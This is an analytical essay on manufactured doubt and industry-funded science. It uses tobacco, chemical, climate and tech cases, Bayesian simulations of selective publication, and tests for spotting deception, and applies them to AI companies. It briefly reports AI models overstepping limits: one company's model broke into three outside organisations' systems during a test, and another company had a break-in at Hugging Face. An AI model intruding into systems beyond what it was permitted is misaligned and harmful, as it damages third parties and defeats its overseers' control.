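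The consumer group Public Citizen attacked the letter the same day. In *Big Tech Sends Hypocritical AI ‘Warning’ Letter*, its AI policy director, JB Branch, said the companies had fought regulation "tooth and nail" and were now asking for help with dangers they had helped to create. Branch argued that if the threat justified urgent government action, it also justified binding rules and independent oversight. The companies had recently provided examples of the threat. One was OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face. Another came from Anthropic, which had disclosed that one of its models broke into three outside organisations' systems during a test, according to The Irish Times' *Tech giants warn that window to defend against AI attacks is narrowing* (2026).

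Branch treated the signatories as one group, although they had taken different positions on regulation. Stan (*OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic spent a record $3.17 million on federal lobbying in the second quarter. Gold (*Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, 2026) reports that Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter. Those totals do not show whether the lobbyists were asking for weaker or stronger rules.

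OpenAI and Anthropic could reply to Branch that they had already asked for oversight. In June both had called for an international body that could slow AI development, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*. But supporting such a body does not constrain a company until governments create it. OpenAI gave a better answer in September, when it endorsed a federal plan for mandatory outside safety reviews, which CBS News described in *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. The endorsement came after the break-in, so it does not refute Branch's complaint about earlier years. Fight for the Future's *Don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026) concluded, much as Branch did, that the industry cannot regulate itself and that the danger is a reason for strict regulation.

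### Baum's prediction

In 2018 the risk researcher Seth Baum warned that companies could use scepticism about superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, as tobacco companies had used doubt that smoking causes cancer. Baum saw little sign of this at the time. Only two of the 45 projects that an earlier survey had found working on human-like general AI dismissed concerns about the risks. But he thought the tactic could work even better for AI than it had for tobacco, because many of the leading experts would work for the companies and nobody could study a superintelligence before it existed.

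Both conditions still hold, and some opponents of regulation have used the argument Baum foresaw, as NetChoice did against SB 1047. Baum also worried that companies such as Facebook and Google could use their platforms to influence public opinion, but nobody has shown that they have done so to spread doubt about superintelligence.

The main difference from the tobacco strategy is that the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic now publicise the risk. Baum had also suggested that a company might express concern to look responsible and avoid regulation, much as polluters advertise their environmental work. Because he described several possible responses without saying which was most likely, companies' later behaviour cannot easily prove him wrong. His narrower comparison with tobacco fits some trade associations and investors better than it fits the laboratories that build the most capable models.

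### Who pays for the warnings

Wealthy people also fund AI safety research and advocacy. One of the largest funders is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which mainly distributes the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Moskovitz also invested early in Anthropic. Jaan Tallinn, who helped create Skype, co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, and led Anthropic's first large funding round. In 2025 the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan complained that an "AI safety industrial complex" was using its influence in California to make laws for the whole country.

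Philip Morris earned more if people believed cigarettes were safe, but most of these donors to AI safety earn nothing if people believe AI is dangerous. The motives of a donor who owns part of an AI company are more complicated, because strict rules could reduce the value of the investment or protect the company from competitors. Donors can also influence a field without seeking profit. A foundation that fears extinction will tend to support researchers who take that risk seriously, and an advocacy group that decided the danger was small might lose its funding.

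Readers should therefore ask of both sides who paid for a study and whether the funder could change or withhold the results. The investor Reid Hoffman, for example, disclosed that his firm had invested in Anthropic when he defended the company against Sacks. The survey Alexander cites needs the same scrutiny because AI Impacts, the research group that produced it, has received money from Open Philanthropy. That funding does not make the results wrong. Researchers who worry about AI may also have been more willing to answer, which critics can check by comparing respondents with non-respondents.

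## How selective funding misleads without false data

A funder can mislead people without changing any result. The tobacco industry's research committee paid for sound work on the biology of cancer, DuPont withheld its blood test results, and Meta published research on Facebook's benefits but not its pilot study on quitting the platform. Much of what the public read was true, but the companies had influenced which true findings reached them. Philosophers of science have used computer simulations to study how much this selection can shift beliefs. A small calculation shows the basic effect.

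### Eight true but misleading studies

Suppose that 60 per cent of animals exposed to a chemical fall ill. Scientists don't know this yet and are trying to decide whether the figure is 60 per cent or 40 per cent, the normal rate for unexposed animals. The manufacturer divides 500 exposed animals into 50 studies of ten. On average six of the ten fall ill, but small groups vary a lot, and each study has about a 17 per cent chance of showing four or fewer ill. The firm can therefore expect about eight such studies. It publishes those and files away the rest.

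The firm's success depends on how it divides up the animals.

| Studies | Animals in each | Chance that a study shows fewer than half ill | Number of such studies to expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 40% | 200 |
| 50 | 10 | 17% | 8 |
| 10 | 50 | 6% | 0.6 |
| 5 | 100 | under 2% | 0.08 |

No journal would publish a study of one animal, so the firm has to use more animals per study. With five studies of 100 animals each, it would probably have no convenient result to publish.

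How much the eight studies should change a reader's beliefs depends on each study's likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable its result is under one hypothesis than under the other. An ill animal is 1.5 times as probable if the chemical is harmful (60 per cent against 40), and a healthy animal is 1.5 times as probable if the chemical is harmless. In a study with six ill animals and four healthy ones, the four healthy animals cancel out four of the ill ones. The two remaining ill animals give a likelihood ratio of 1.5 × 1.5, or 2.25, in favour of harm. A study with four ill animals and six healthy ones has a ratio of 2.25 in favour of the chemical being harmless.

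A reader starts at even odds and sees five independent studies, each with six of ten ill. Each study multiplies the odds of harm by 2.25, so the five together raise them to about 58 to 1, and the reader is 98 per cent sure that the chemical is harmful. The reader then sees the firm's eight studies, each with four of ten ill. Each of these divides the odds by 2.25, so the eight together divide them by about 657. The odds fall to 0.088 to 1, and the reader's belief in harm falls to 8 per cent.

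The reader did the arithmetic correctly but assumed that the firm had run only these eight studies. The full set would have shown about 300 ill animals and 200 healthy ones, which is overwhelming evidence of harm. The example also understates how far the reader would be misled, because some of the eight studies would probably show three or fewer ill animals and lower the reader's belief in harm even further.

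### The propagandist model

A company can mislead without running studies of its own. Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018), in *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, simulated a community of honest scientists and a propagandist who does no research and only passes on the scientists' results. The scientists choose between two actions, such as two treatments for a disease. Everyone knows that treatment A works half the time. Treatment B works slightly more often, say 55 per cent of the time, but the scientists know only that its success rate is either 55 or 45 per cent.

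In each round, the scientists who think B is probably better try it a fixed number of times, such as ten. Those who prefer A use A and learn nothing new about B. The scientists share their results with their neighbours in a network, and everyone updates their beliefs using Bayes' rule, the method in the animal example. Policymakers run no tests. They start out sceptical of B and update in the same way on results from some of the scientists. The propagandist sees every scientist's results and sends all the policymakers only those that make B look worse than A. The simulation ends when the scientists have all given up on B or are all more than 99 per cent sure that it is better.

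The policymakers' beliefs lagged only slightly behind the scientists' when there was no propagandist. In many versions of the simulation, adding the propagandist left the policymakers nearly certain of the wrong answer while the scientists settled on the right one. Weatherall and colleagues left out the runs in which the scientists got it wrong, at most about a tenth of the total.

They describe the process as a tug of war, and the animal example can show who wins. Suppose 20 scientists each test ten animals per round. Only the difference between the number of ill and healthy animals affects the odds, and an average study has two more ill than healthy. About three of the 20 studies will show four or fewer ill animals, and together those studies will have about nine more healthy animals than ill ones. The propagandist passes on only these. A policymaker who also hears directly from four scientists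 gets an average surplus of eight ill animals from them, which doesn't offset the propagandist's nine healthy ones, so the policymaker drifts towards the wrong answer. With five scientists the surplus is ten, enough to shift the drift towards the right answer.

More research can therefore make things worse. If the field grows to 100 scientists, the propagandist has about 17 convenient studies to pass on each round, and a policymaker has to hear from at least 24 scientists to keep favoring the correct conclusion. A long scientific debate also hurts policymakers whenever the propagandist is winning, because each round moves them further from the truth. But in earlier simulations, the philosopher Kevin Zollman found that slow debate often helps scientists by keeping them from settling too early on a wrong theory.

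Weatherall and colleagues also simulated a propagandist who, like the chemical firm, runs studies and hides the inconvenient ones. Passing on other people's studies was often more effective, especially in a large field where scientists run small studies on a hard question. It is also cheaper, and readers have less reason to distrust research that the industry did not pay for.

Journalists can have a similar effect by accident. In another version, policymakers learned only from a reporter who passed on one result for each side in every round. They still moved towards the truth, but never faster than if the reporter had picked two results at random, and often much more slowly.

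### Industrial selection

A company can bias a field even if every scientist publishes all their results. *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) describes how a company can fund honest scientists whose methods already tend to give results that favour the company, so that these scientists produce more work and their work gains standing. Holman and Bruner call this industrial selection, and their main example is a group of heart drugs.

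Irregular heartbeats often precede fatal heart attacks, so in the 1970s drugs that suppressed them seemed likely to save lives. Bernard Lown of Harvard, who proposed the idea, warned that the drugs might make the problem worse, and his group judged the drugs by whether patients survived. Two other researchers, Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle, tested whether the drugs made heartbeats regular, which took days or weeks instead of years. Drug companies funded both. When Winkle found potentially deadly side effects and began more rigorous studies, the companies cancelled his contracts. Morganroth continued to view the drugs favourably, and the companies arranged for him to chair a conference on how the FDA should evaluate them.

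In 1989 a large trial found that the drugs increased deaths. The drugs may have killed tens or even hundreds of thousands of people. The James Lind Library, which documents the history of medical testing, explains that small trials that measured only heart rhythm could hardly have revealed the increase in deaths. Morganroth had recommended the same methods before the companies paid him, so he could honestly say that the money had not changed his mind.

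Holman and Bruner then simulated 20 researchers who care only about the truth but whose methods differ. The drug is slightly worse than no treatment. A company pays for extra experiments by anyone whose method makes the drug look sufficiently better than it is. When a researcher leaves, a newcomer copies a colleague's method and is more likely to copy a colleague who runs more experiments. If two researchers run 75 experiments each, a newcomer is equally likely to copy either. If the company pays for 100 more by one of them, that researcher runs 175 of the 250 experiments, and the newcomer has a 70 per cent chance of copying that researcher's method.

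In the simulation, the company's funding made the field less likely to reach the truth, and more funding made it less likely still. The funding had no such effect when all the researchers used the same method, because the company had no favourable method to select.

Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto (2023), in *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias*, object that the simulated company knows in advance how each researcher's method is biased, which no real company could. They built a version with 100 scientists in which the company learns by trial and error from the studies it funds. The company could still disrupt agreement on the truth, and when the scientists' methods varied widely, it could push the field to the opposite conclusion. But this company could afford to fund every scientist, which few real companies could.

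They also cite the funding effect in medicine, which appears even though company-sponsored clinical studies are at least as good as independent ones by standard checks. Industrial selection could explain this, but so could selective publication.

### Research on other causes

A company can also pay for sound research on a different cause of the same harm. The tobacco industry's committee supported Wilhelm Hueper of the National Cancer Institute, who showed convincingly that asbestos causes lung cancer. Cigarette makers could use his finding to suggest that something other than smoking had made smokers ill.

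Selectively funded research can lower suspicion of a product even among people who reason perfectly. Suppose a town has an outbreak of lung disease that could have been caused only by a factory, mould or both. Before the outbreak, each had an even chance of being harmful enough to cause one. The outbreak raises the probability that the factory is harmful from 50 to 67 per cent. If good research then proves that the mould is harmful, the probability for the factory falls back to 50 per cent, although nobody has learned anything new about the factory. That inference is correct, but if the factory's owner paid for the research on mould and nobody paid for research on the factory, the town will hear only the evidence that lowers its suspicion.

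*The Science for Profit Model* (Legg, Hatchard and Gilmore, 2021), which draws on 68 publications about eight industries, lists research that distracts from a product's harms among corporate strategies. Technology was not one of the eight, but Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe similar research in that industry. Facebook argued in its own study that users were more responsible than its algorithm for polarisation. Google, Facebook and Twitter funded or helped with research on labels and prompts that discourage users from sharing bad content. Users do spread misinformation, and the labels may help, but researchers who mainly study users will learn little about how the platforms' design contributes.

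### How well the remedies work

Larger studies give a propagandist fewer misleading results to promote. Weatherall and colleagues therefore suggest that funders pay for a few large studies instead of many small ones, or that scientists combine their small studies before publishing. Larger studies do not help if everyone measures the wrong thing. A trial of a million patients that records only their heartbeats cannot show whether the drug keeps them alive. Requiring large studies can also favour companies, since a platform can experiment on millions of users while academics have to recruit and pay their participants.

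Registration, which means announcing a study publicly before running it, would undo the chemical firm's trick by revealing that it had run 50 studies. If the chemical were harmless, about 32 of them would show four or fewer ill. If the firm could show only eight such studies, readers would become more confident of harm, instead of taking the eight as evidence of safety.

Registration can leave gaps. The academics who studied the 2020 election with Meta registered their plans in advance, but they disclosed about three dozen departures from the plan for one study. It later emerged that Meta had introduced 63 temporary measures that reduced harmful content during the study. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare this to fitting filters on a factory only while someone measures its pollution.

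Readers could instead trust sponsored studies less. If the reader in the animal example ignores the firm's eight studies, belief in harm stays at 98 per cent. If the reader counts each as half a study, belief falls only to 69 per cent, but the firm can offset this by producing 16 such studies instead of eight. Ignoring the firm's studies protects the reader better against manipulation, but the reader would also miss good evidence if the chemical were harmless.

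People are also bad at discounting for a funder's influence. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Sponsor Influences on the Quality and Independence of Health Research* (2023), Sunita Sah, who studies conflicts of interest, said that people shown a disclosure often ignore it or discount the advice erratically, because they don't know how much the money has biased it. In the simulations of *Scientific Polarization* (2017), distrust could polarise scientists even when they shared only unbiased evidence. Discounting studies by funder also does nothing against a propagandist who passes on independent research.

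Holman and Bruner found that public funding can make the problem of industrial selection worse. In their simulation, a public funder that rewarded the most productive researchers often rewarded those whom the company had made productive. Ignoring company-funded work when choosing whom to support fixed this, but a real funder would have to know which work companies had paid for. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto found that funding scientists at random also weakened the company's influence. They did not simulate a merit-based funder for comparison, and they want more research before anyone commits to a lottery. Most real proposals would hold the lottery only after rejecting applications of poor quality.

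In *Bending Pharmaceutical Science*, Beyermann (2025) argues that the rules for selling medicines limit industry's influence by restricting which research methods count. This works only if the required methods measure the right outcome. Although the FDA oversaw the testing of the heart drugs, a regular heartbeat still became the usual measure of success.

### What the models leave out

The policymakers in these simulations never ask what might be missing, but a real regulator might notice that the firm's eight studies are improbably favourable. Even if the chemical were harmless, about 37 per cent of studies would show five or more ill, so eight in a row with four or fewer would happen less than 3 per cent of the time. A firm could avoid suspicion by also publishing a few unfavourable results. Regulators can commission reviews that combine all the published studies, but these cannot include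 studies that nobody knows about.

Considering only two hypotheses also exaggerates the effect. In the example's 13 studies, 62 of 130 animals fell ill. A reader who could consider any rate would estimate about 48 per cent, and might conclude that the chemical does some harm but less than the independent studies suggest. That reader would be wrong about the size of the risk, but much less wrong than someone who thought the chemical was probably harmless.

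Selection can also happen without a propagandist. *A Bayesian Agent-Based Framework for Argument Exchange Across Networks* (2023) simulated 50 people who each shared only the piece of evidence they found most convincing. Their beliefs stayed scattered, although none of them acted in bad faith. A one-sided collection of evidence therefore does not prove that anyone set out to mislead.

Simulations can show that a strategy could work, but not that it did. Weatherall and colleagues accept this and rely on historians for evidence of what the tobacco companies did. They argue that the two kinds of evidence together make it likely that the strategy contributed substantially to the delay. The simulations make this claim more plausible, but they cannot separate the effect of doubt from the effects of other causes.

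### How well the models fit AI risk

These models of selective funding fit some AI research well. A developer can test the same AI model many times with different prompts and report only the most reassuring results, much as the chemical firm did with its animals. Developers also control access to their strongest AI models, so policymakers may hear from few independent scientists. Researchers still disagree about how to measure dangerous abilities, which gives a sponsor more methods to choose from.

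But AI products change much faster than the simulations assume. In the simulations, treatment B works equally well in every round, so evidence accumulates. By the time the trial of novices in a biology laboratory reported its results, developers had released newer AI models than the ones it tested. A company can truthfully object that a study is about an old product, and critics can say the same about a reassuring result, so the question can stay open even if neither side hides anything.

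The models fit worst when a harm might happen only once. Suppose a reader thinks the annual chance of some AI catastrophe is equally likely to be 1 per cent or 0.1 per cent. Five years without a catastrophe should lower the reader's belief in the higher figure only from 50 to 49 per cent. Everyone sees the same uneventful record, so a company has no repeated trials from which to pick convenient results.

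It could still select indirect evidence, such as tests of dangerous abilities or reports of near misses. But experts disagree about how much a near miss should raise the estimated probability of a catastrophe. The propagandist model cannot represent that disagreement, because its policymakers all know exactly how strongly each result counts for or against treatment B.

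## Telling manufactured doubt from honest disagreement

Evidence can become one-sided without anyone acting in bad faith, so researchers trying to identify manufactured doubt usually look at how a company behaves. Two teams have published checklists of suspicious conduct, but honest companies and campaigners do many of the things on both lists, so a match proves little without stronger evidence.

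### Two checklists

Goldberg and Vandenberg began with documents from the tobacco industry and listed every deceptive tactic they found. They then looked for the same tactics in their other four cases and added any new ones. Five of their 28 tactics appeared in all five cases: attacking the design of studies, recruiting reputable supporters, misrepresenting data, using exaggerated or absolute language, and influencing governments. The researchers expect these five to be the most convincing signs of manufactured doubt in a new case.

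They had no honest companies for comparison, so that expectation is hard to justify. They also write that the tactics should not count equally, since suppressing information is stronger evidence than hosting a one-sided conference. Suppression appeared in only four of their cases, but it is much harder to explain as innocent.

To build the Science for Profit Model, Legg and colleagues started with six categories from an earlier study of five industries. They read the 68 publications they were reviewing line by line and added a category whenever they found something new. They identified 64 specific strategies, which they grouped into 19 types and then into five broad aims, such as influencing which research gets published or how governments use it. All eight industries pursued at least four of the five aims. Tobacco companies used all 19 types of strategy, chemical companies 18 and gambling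 companies 10.

The low score for gambling may only mean that fewer people have sued gambling companies. Legg and colleagues found more strategies in industries where lawsuits had made internal documents public, and they warn readers not to treat a gap in their table as evidence of good behaviour.

Their list also includes attempts to change the rules of evidence. Philip Morris was the driving force behind America's Information Quality Act, which lets companies and other outsiders challenge the science that federal agencies use. In the law's first five years, the chemical, food and fossil fuel industries used it to dispute minor points in many separate studies. An agency that relies on the combined evidence from 30 imperfect studies can lose its case this way even if nobody rebuts the overall pattern.

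### Why shared tactics prove little

Suppose that 90 per cent of companies that manufacture doubt attack the design of unwelcome studies, and that 80 per cent of honest companies do too. An attack then raises the odds that a company is manufacturing doubt by only an eighth. Even five independent signs of this strength would raise the probability from 50 to 64 per cent. Suppose also that 60 per cent of dishonest companies and 5 per cent of honest ones hide a study that contradicts their public statements. Finding one such study raises the probability from 50 to 92 per cent. These percentages are invented, and nobody seems to have measured the real ones.

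Christopher Snowdon of the Institute of Economic Affairs (IEA), a British free-market think tank, makes the missing comparison his main complaint in *The Corporate Playbook* (Snowdon, 2025). He points to a list of 35 papers on the political tactics of "unhealthy commodity industries" and notes that none of the papers had a control group. Researchers have found much the same tactics among makers of baby formula and medicines, so he suspects that any industry would use them under similar political pressure.

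Snowdon compares the tobacco industry's strategies with those of health campaigners. An earlier study had listed six industry strategies: supplying information, building coalitions, proposing alternatives to regulation, taking legal action, dividing or discrediting opponents, and offering financial incentives. Snowdon checked this list against articles by staff of the pressure group Action on Smoking and Health about their campaign for England's 2007 smoking ban. He found every strategy except financial incentives. The group had lobbied members of parliament, commissioned research to answer ministers' objections, tried to split pubs and restaurants from the tobacco companies, and worked with a law firm to threaten employers with lawsuits.

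Snowdon also objects to how people use the comparison with tobacco. Some public health academics want governments to exclude alcohol, food and gambling companies from policymaking, as many already exclude tobacco companies. If ordinary lobbying is enough to exclude a company, one side of a political argument can use exclusion to silence the other. He adds that a company's denial of harm may be true. Tobacco companies denied that smoking caused cancer, and phone companies deny that mobile phones do, but that does not mean mobile phones cause cancer.

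Snowdon is right that lobbying and coalitions are normal politics, but his account of the smoking campaign doesn't show the campaigners hiding results that contradicted their claims. He says the tobacco story was scandalous because executives "suppressed evidence unfavourable to their product", and he finds little or no evidence that food, alcohol or gambling companies did the same. However, Legg and colleagues report that the gambling industry has made scientists sign away their right to publish, which comes close to suppressing evidence.

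Snowdon's paper does not say who funds the IEA. Readers would want to know whether the donors include the industries he defends, but his point about control groups would be equally sound if they did.

### Five stronger tests

Stronger evidence of manufactured doubt is conduct that an honest objector would have little reason for. The clearest example is a public statement that the company's own records contradict. The Global Climate Coalition, for instance, removed its own expert's rebuttal of theories that it went on promoting. The dates of the statement and the records matter, because the statement may have been true when it was made. It also matters who knew, since one worried employee's memo does not establish what the company believed.

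Hidden sponsorship is another sign of manufactured doubt. Philip Morris created a front group because its arguments would have persuaded fewer people under its own name. A missing disclosure is weaker evidence, because it may reflect an author's carelessness rather than a company's attempt to hide its role. *Science, Policy, and the Transparency of Values* describes a dispute over chemicals that interfere with hormones, in which critics called an editorial's missing conflict-of-interest statement a crucial flaw. Readers needed that information, but even with it they would have had to evaluate the editorial's arguments.

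A company may also apply a strict standard of proof only to findings it dislikes. Egilman and Billings, quoted by Legg and colleagues, describe how companies respond to evidence that a chemical causes cancer. If the evidence comes from people, the companies ask for animal studies, and if it comes from animals, they ask for human studies. Either request can be reasonable, but a company that always asks for whichever kind is missing has no consistent standard.

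In *When is Scientific Dissent Epistemically Inappropriate?*, the philosopher Boaz Miller gives an example from research on genetically modified maize. An industry researcher found that almost all the ladybirds that ate the maize had died after eight days. In the next experiment, the researcher stopped recording after seven days and declared it safe.

Scientists without an industry sponsor can also apply standards of evidence inconsistently. *The Science Police*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes how the ecologist Mark Vellend sent *Nature* a paper in 2013 that challenged a core belief of conservation biology. A reviewer argued that its "large policy implications" raised the bar for acceptance. A higher bar makes sense where a mistake would do serious harm, but only if the reviewer would have set the same bar for a paper with the opposite result.

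Some companies call for more research while obstructing it. According to Legg and colleagues, when a Philip Morris scientist's experiments on nicotine addiction in rats were going badly for the company, it told the scientist to close the laboratory, kill the animals and never try to publish. Declining to pay for a study is weaker evidence of manufactured doubt, since the study may be a poor one. But the reason for declining can make the evidence stronger, as when DuPont's executives chose to wait until someone sued.

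Finally, a company may refuse to say what evidence would change its mind. David Kessler, a former head of the FDA, described a script that tobacco executives had to learn, which amounted to repeating "not proven" whatever the evidence. DuPont, by contrast, agreed in its 2005 settlement to accept the findings of a panel of scientists under a standard fixed in advance. The standard also has to be achievable. Philip Morris named one for passive smoking that would have excluded almost any realistic result. A company's silence proves little if nobody has asked it what evidence it would accept, and people who call a product dangerous should also be able to say what evidence would reassure them.

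### Applying the tests

In the table, "documented" means internal records, court findings or public statements show the conduct. "Alleged" means someone has made a serious accusation or the evidence is suggestive, but important doubts remain. "Absent" means the available evidence suggests the conduct did not occur, and "unknown" means there is too little evidence to judge.

| Case | Records contradict public statements | Hidden sponsorship | Double standard of proof | Obstructed research | Refusal to say what would suffice |
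|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tobacco | Documented | Documented | Documented | Documented | Alleged |
| Benzene | Alleged | Unknown | Unknown | Absent | Unknown |
| PFAS (DuPont) | Documented | Unknown | Alleged | Documented | Absent from 2005 |
| Climate | Documented | Alleged | Documented | Absent | Alleged |
| Meta: teenagers' mental health | Alleged | Unknown | Alleged | Alleged | Unknown |
| NetChoice: catastrophic AI risk | Unknown | Absent | Documented | Unknown | Unknown |
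| OpenAI: catastrophic risk | Alleged | Unknown | Unknown | Alleged | Absent |
| Anthropic: catastrophic risk | Documented, but slight | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Absent |
| OpenAI: job losses | Alleged | Unknown | Unknown | Alleged | Unknown |
| Google: bias and misinformation | Alleged | Unknown | Alleged | Alleged | Unknown |

The benzene companies' record is better than their reputation. They planned for results that suited them, but they also paid for a study that confirmed benzene causes leukaemia. Exxon also published much of its climate research, so the case against it depends on what its executives said.

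Most of Meta's entries are marked "alleged" because courts have disagreed about its lawyers' advice on research, and because nobody has shown that staff carried out their plan against Haidt. Odgers, boyd and Gelman all deny taking part in the plan.

The AI companies disagree with one another and with their trade associations about catastrophic risk. NetChoice and its allies held forecasts of disaster to a stricter standard than their own forecast of economic damage, but they did so in a signed public letter that anyone could answer. They also asked for a veto of a bill that would have required safety tests, but the bill had many other provisions they could object to, so the request is not good evidence that they wanted to prevent research.

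OpenAI and Anthropic both warn of catastrophe and publish frameworks naming the AI abilities that would lead them to add safeguards. The suspicions about OpenAI are narrower, namely that it kept quiet about an incident involving its agents and dismissed a researcher for talking to METR, though it denies that the dismissals were about safety concerns. Anthropic's "slight" entry refers to a small gap between what it said publicly and privately about how much AI was speeding up its research.

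The accusations about present harms resemble the older cases more closely, because they involve findings that a company might not want customers or legislators to read. Even for these, the evidence is thin. No one has identified a study that OpenAI withheld, and the evidence about Google is mainly the rewording of one paper.

### When dissent harms science

Philosophers have asked a broader question, which is when dissent does science more harm than good. Biddle and Leuschner (2015), in *Climate Skepticism and the Manufacture of Doubt*, offer an answer based on "inductive risk", the risk of harm from accepting a false claim or rejecting a true one. According to Miller, they consider dissent harmful if it meets four conditions together:

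- Wrongly rejecting the accepted claim would probably have severe consequences.
- The dissenting research breaks established scientific standards.
- The research protects producers from risk at the public's expense.
- The producers and the people at risk are mostly different people.

Tobacco meets all four conditions. Suppose an AI company argues against new rules by citing the trial in which models gave novices no significant help with laboratory biology. Being wrong could be disastrous, and the argument would spare developers a cost while leaving the risk with the public. But citing a randomised trial accurately breaks no scientific standard, so the company's dissent does not count as harmful under these conditions, which seems right. The fourth condition fits extinction badly, since the developers would die too.

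The judgment therefore depends mostly on the condition about standards, where agreement is hardest to reach. The philosophers Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann object that the two sides often disagree about whether anyone has broken a rule, because they disagree about what is signal and what is noise. They also point out that the conditions miss some of the clearest cases, such as people who deny that HIV causes AIDS or that childhood vaccines are safe, because these people are arguing against the interests of drug companies. Missing these cases makes the conditions less useful, but it does not strictly refute Biddle and Leuschner, who claimed only that their conditions are sufficient.

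Miller tries to repair the account. In his version, dissent is inappropriate if it comes from a politically illegitimate process, would distribute the risks of error unfairly, or relies on an unworkable standard of evidence. A researcher could reasonably use a significance threshold of 6 per cent instead of 5, but not 45 per cent, which would barely distinguish a real effect from chance. The fairness condition covers AIDS denial, but it also lets people reject a scientific claim because acting on it would be unjust, even if it might be true. Miller replies that value judgements already shape what scientists accept, so bad values produce bad science.

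If the two sides disagree about who is at risk, Miller would trust a consensus that a diverse group of researchers had reached from several kinds of evidence. Experts have no such consensus on the probability of an AI catastrophe, so his method cannot yet identify harmful dissent on that question.

De Melo-Martín and Intemann think it is a mistake to look for criteria for identifying bad dissent. In *Who's Afraid of Dissent?* they call targeting dissent as an obstacle to policy "misguided and dangerous". In a review of their 2018 book, *The Fight against Doubt*, Furman explains that every rule they considered for excluding bad dissent would also exclude useful science. For instance, a ban on people with a financial stake would have silenced Paul Offit, a leading defender of vaccines who had investments in the vaccine industry.

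They argue that bad dissent does little damage where people trust scientists. Thabo Mbeki, then president of South Africa, suspected mainstream AIDS researchers of racism and turned to fringe scientists. Furman puts the avoidable deaths that followed at 330,000.

Many policy disputes also involve values. The FDA declared an emergency contraceptive safe and effective for females of all ages, but the government kept limits on sales to under-17s until the courts intervened. More safety data would not have persuaded someone who objected on moral grounds. Two legislators could agree that a law would lower the annual chance of an AI disaster by one in a thousand and still disagree about whether that was worth $50 million a year.

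This is a good reason not to treat every opponent of an AI law as a science denier. It is a weaker objection to the five tests, because they are about deception and do not require anyone to stop speaking. For example, journalists can reveal who paid for a study without asking a journal to withdraw it.

### The cost of a wrong accusation

A false charge of denial can damage a field as well as the person accused. Two biologists had listed 77 publications as examples of "invasive species denialism", the rejection of well-supported facts about the harm introduced species do. Munro, Steer and Linklater (2019), in *On allegations of invasive species denialism*, checked 75 of them against the same five criteria and found none that denied scientific facts. Only five contained passages that might fit any of the criteria. When Munro and colleagues asked for the quotations behind the list, one of the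 biologists replied that they had not kept such a record, and later declined to share their notes.

Munro and colleagues think the accusers mistook a dispute about values for one about facts. Whether a newly arrived plant does "harm" depends partly on what people want from a landscape. Munro's team concede that such judgements are highly subjective, and only one of them did the rereading, but they published the evidence for their decisions so others can check it.

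Even in tobacco research, where suspicion of industry money is most justified, it can fall on the wrong person. In *Is the tobacco control movement misrepresenting the acute cardiovascular health effects*, the researcher Michael Siegel writes that he had testified for smoking bans in more than 50 cities. By his account, after he criticised anti-smoking groups for inaccurate scientific claims, people accused him of taking tobacco money and he was expelled from an email list for campaigners. If researchers who find little danger in an AI model expect the same treatment, some will not publish, and policymakers will see a one-sided set of results, just as they would if a company had hidden the rest.

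Failing to identify real deception also does harm, because the product stays on sale. But a regulator can ask for a company's records without accusing it of deception.

### The missing archive

Goldberg and Vandenberg write that legal discovery, which forces the parties in a lawsuit to hand over documents, was essential to all five of their cases. Most AI companies have never had to hand over documents on this scale. Outsiders learn about them mainly from former staff, journalists, a few outside evaluations and the companies' own disclosures. Meta is a partial exception, but the documents released through lawsuits are mostly about social media.

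This limits what anyone can conclude from finding no hidden study. In the earlier example, 60 per cent of dishonest companies and 5 per cent of honest ones hid a contradictory study. If investigators read every file and find none, the probability that the company is manufacturing doubt falls from 50 to 30 per cent. If outsiders would discover only one hidden study in ten, finding none lowers the probability only to 49 per cent.

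The archives are also a biased sample, because people mostly sue companies they already suspect. They show how dishonest companies behaved, but not how many honest companies wrote equally embarrassing memos. And they become public late. In 1960 Reynolds already had Alan Rodgman's findings on carcinogens in its cigarettes, but an outsider applying the five tests would have had to enter "unknown" for what the company knew.
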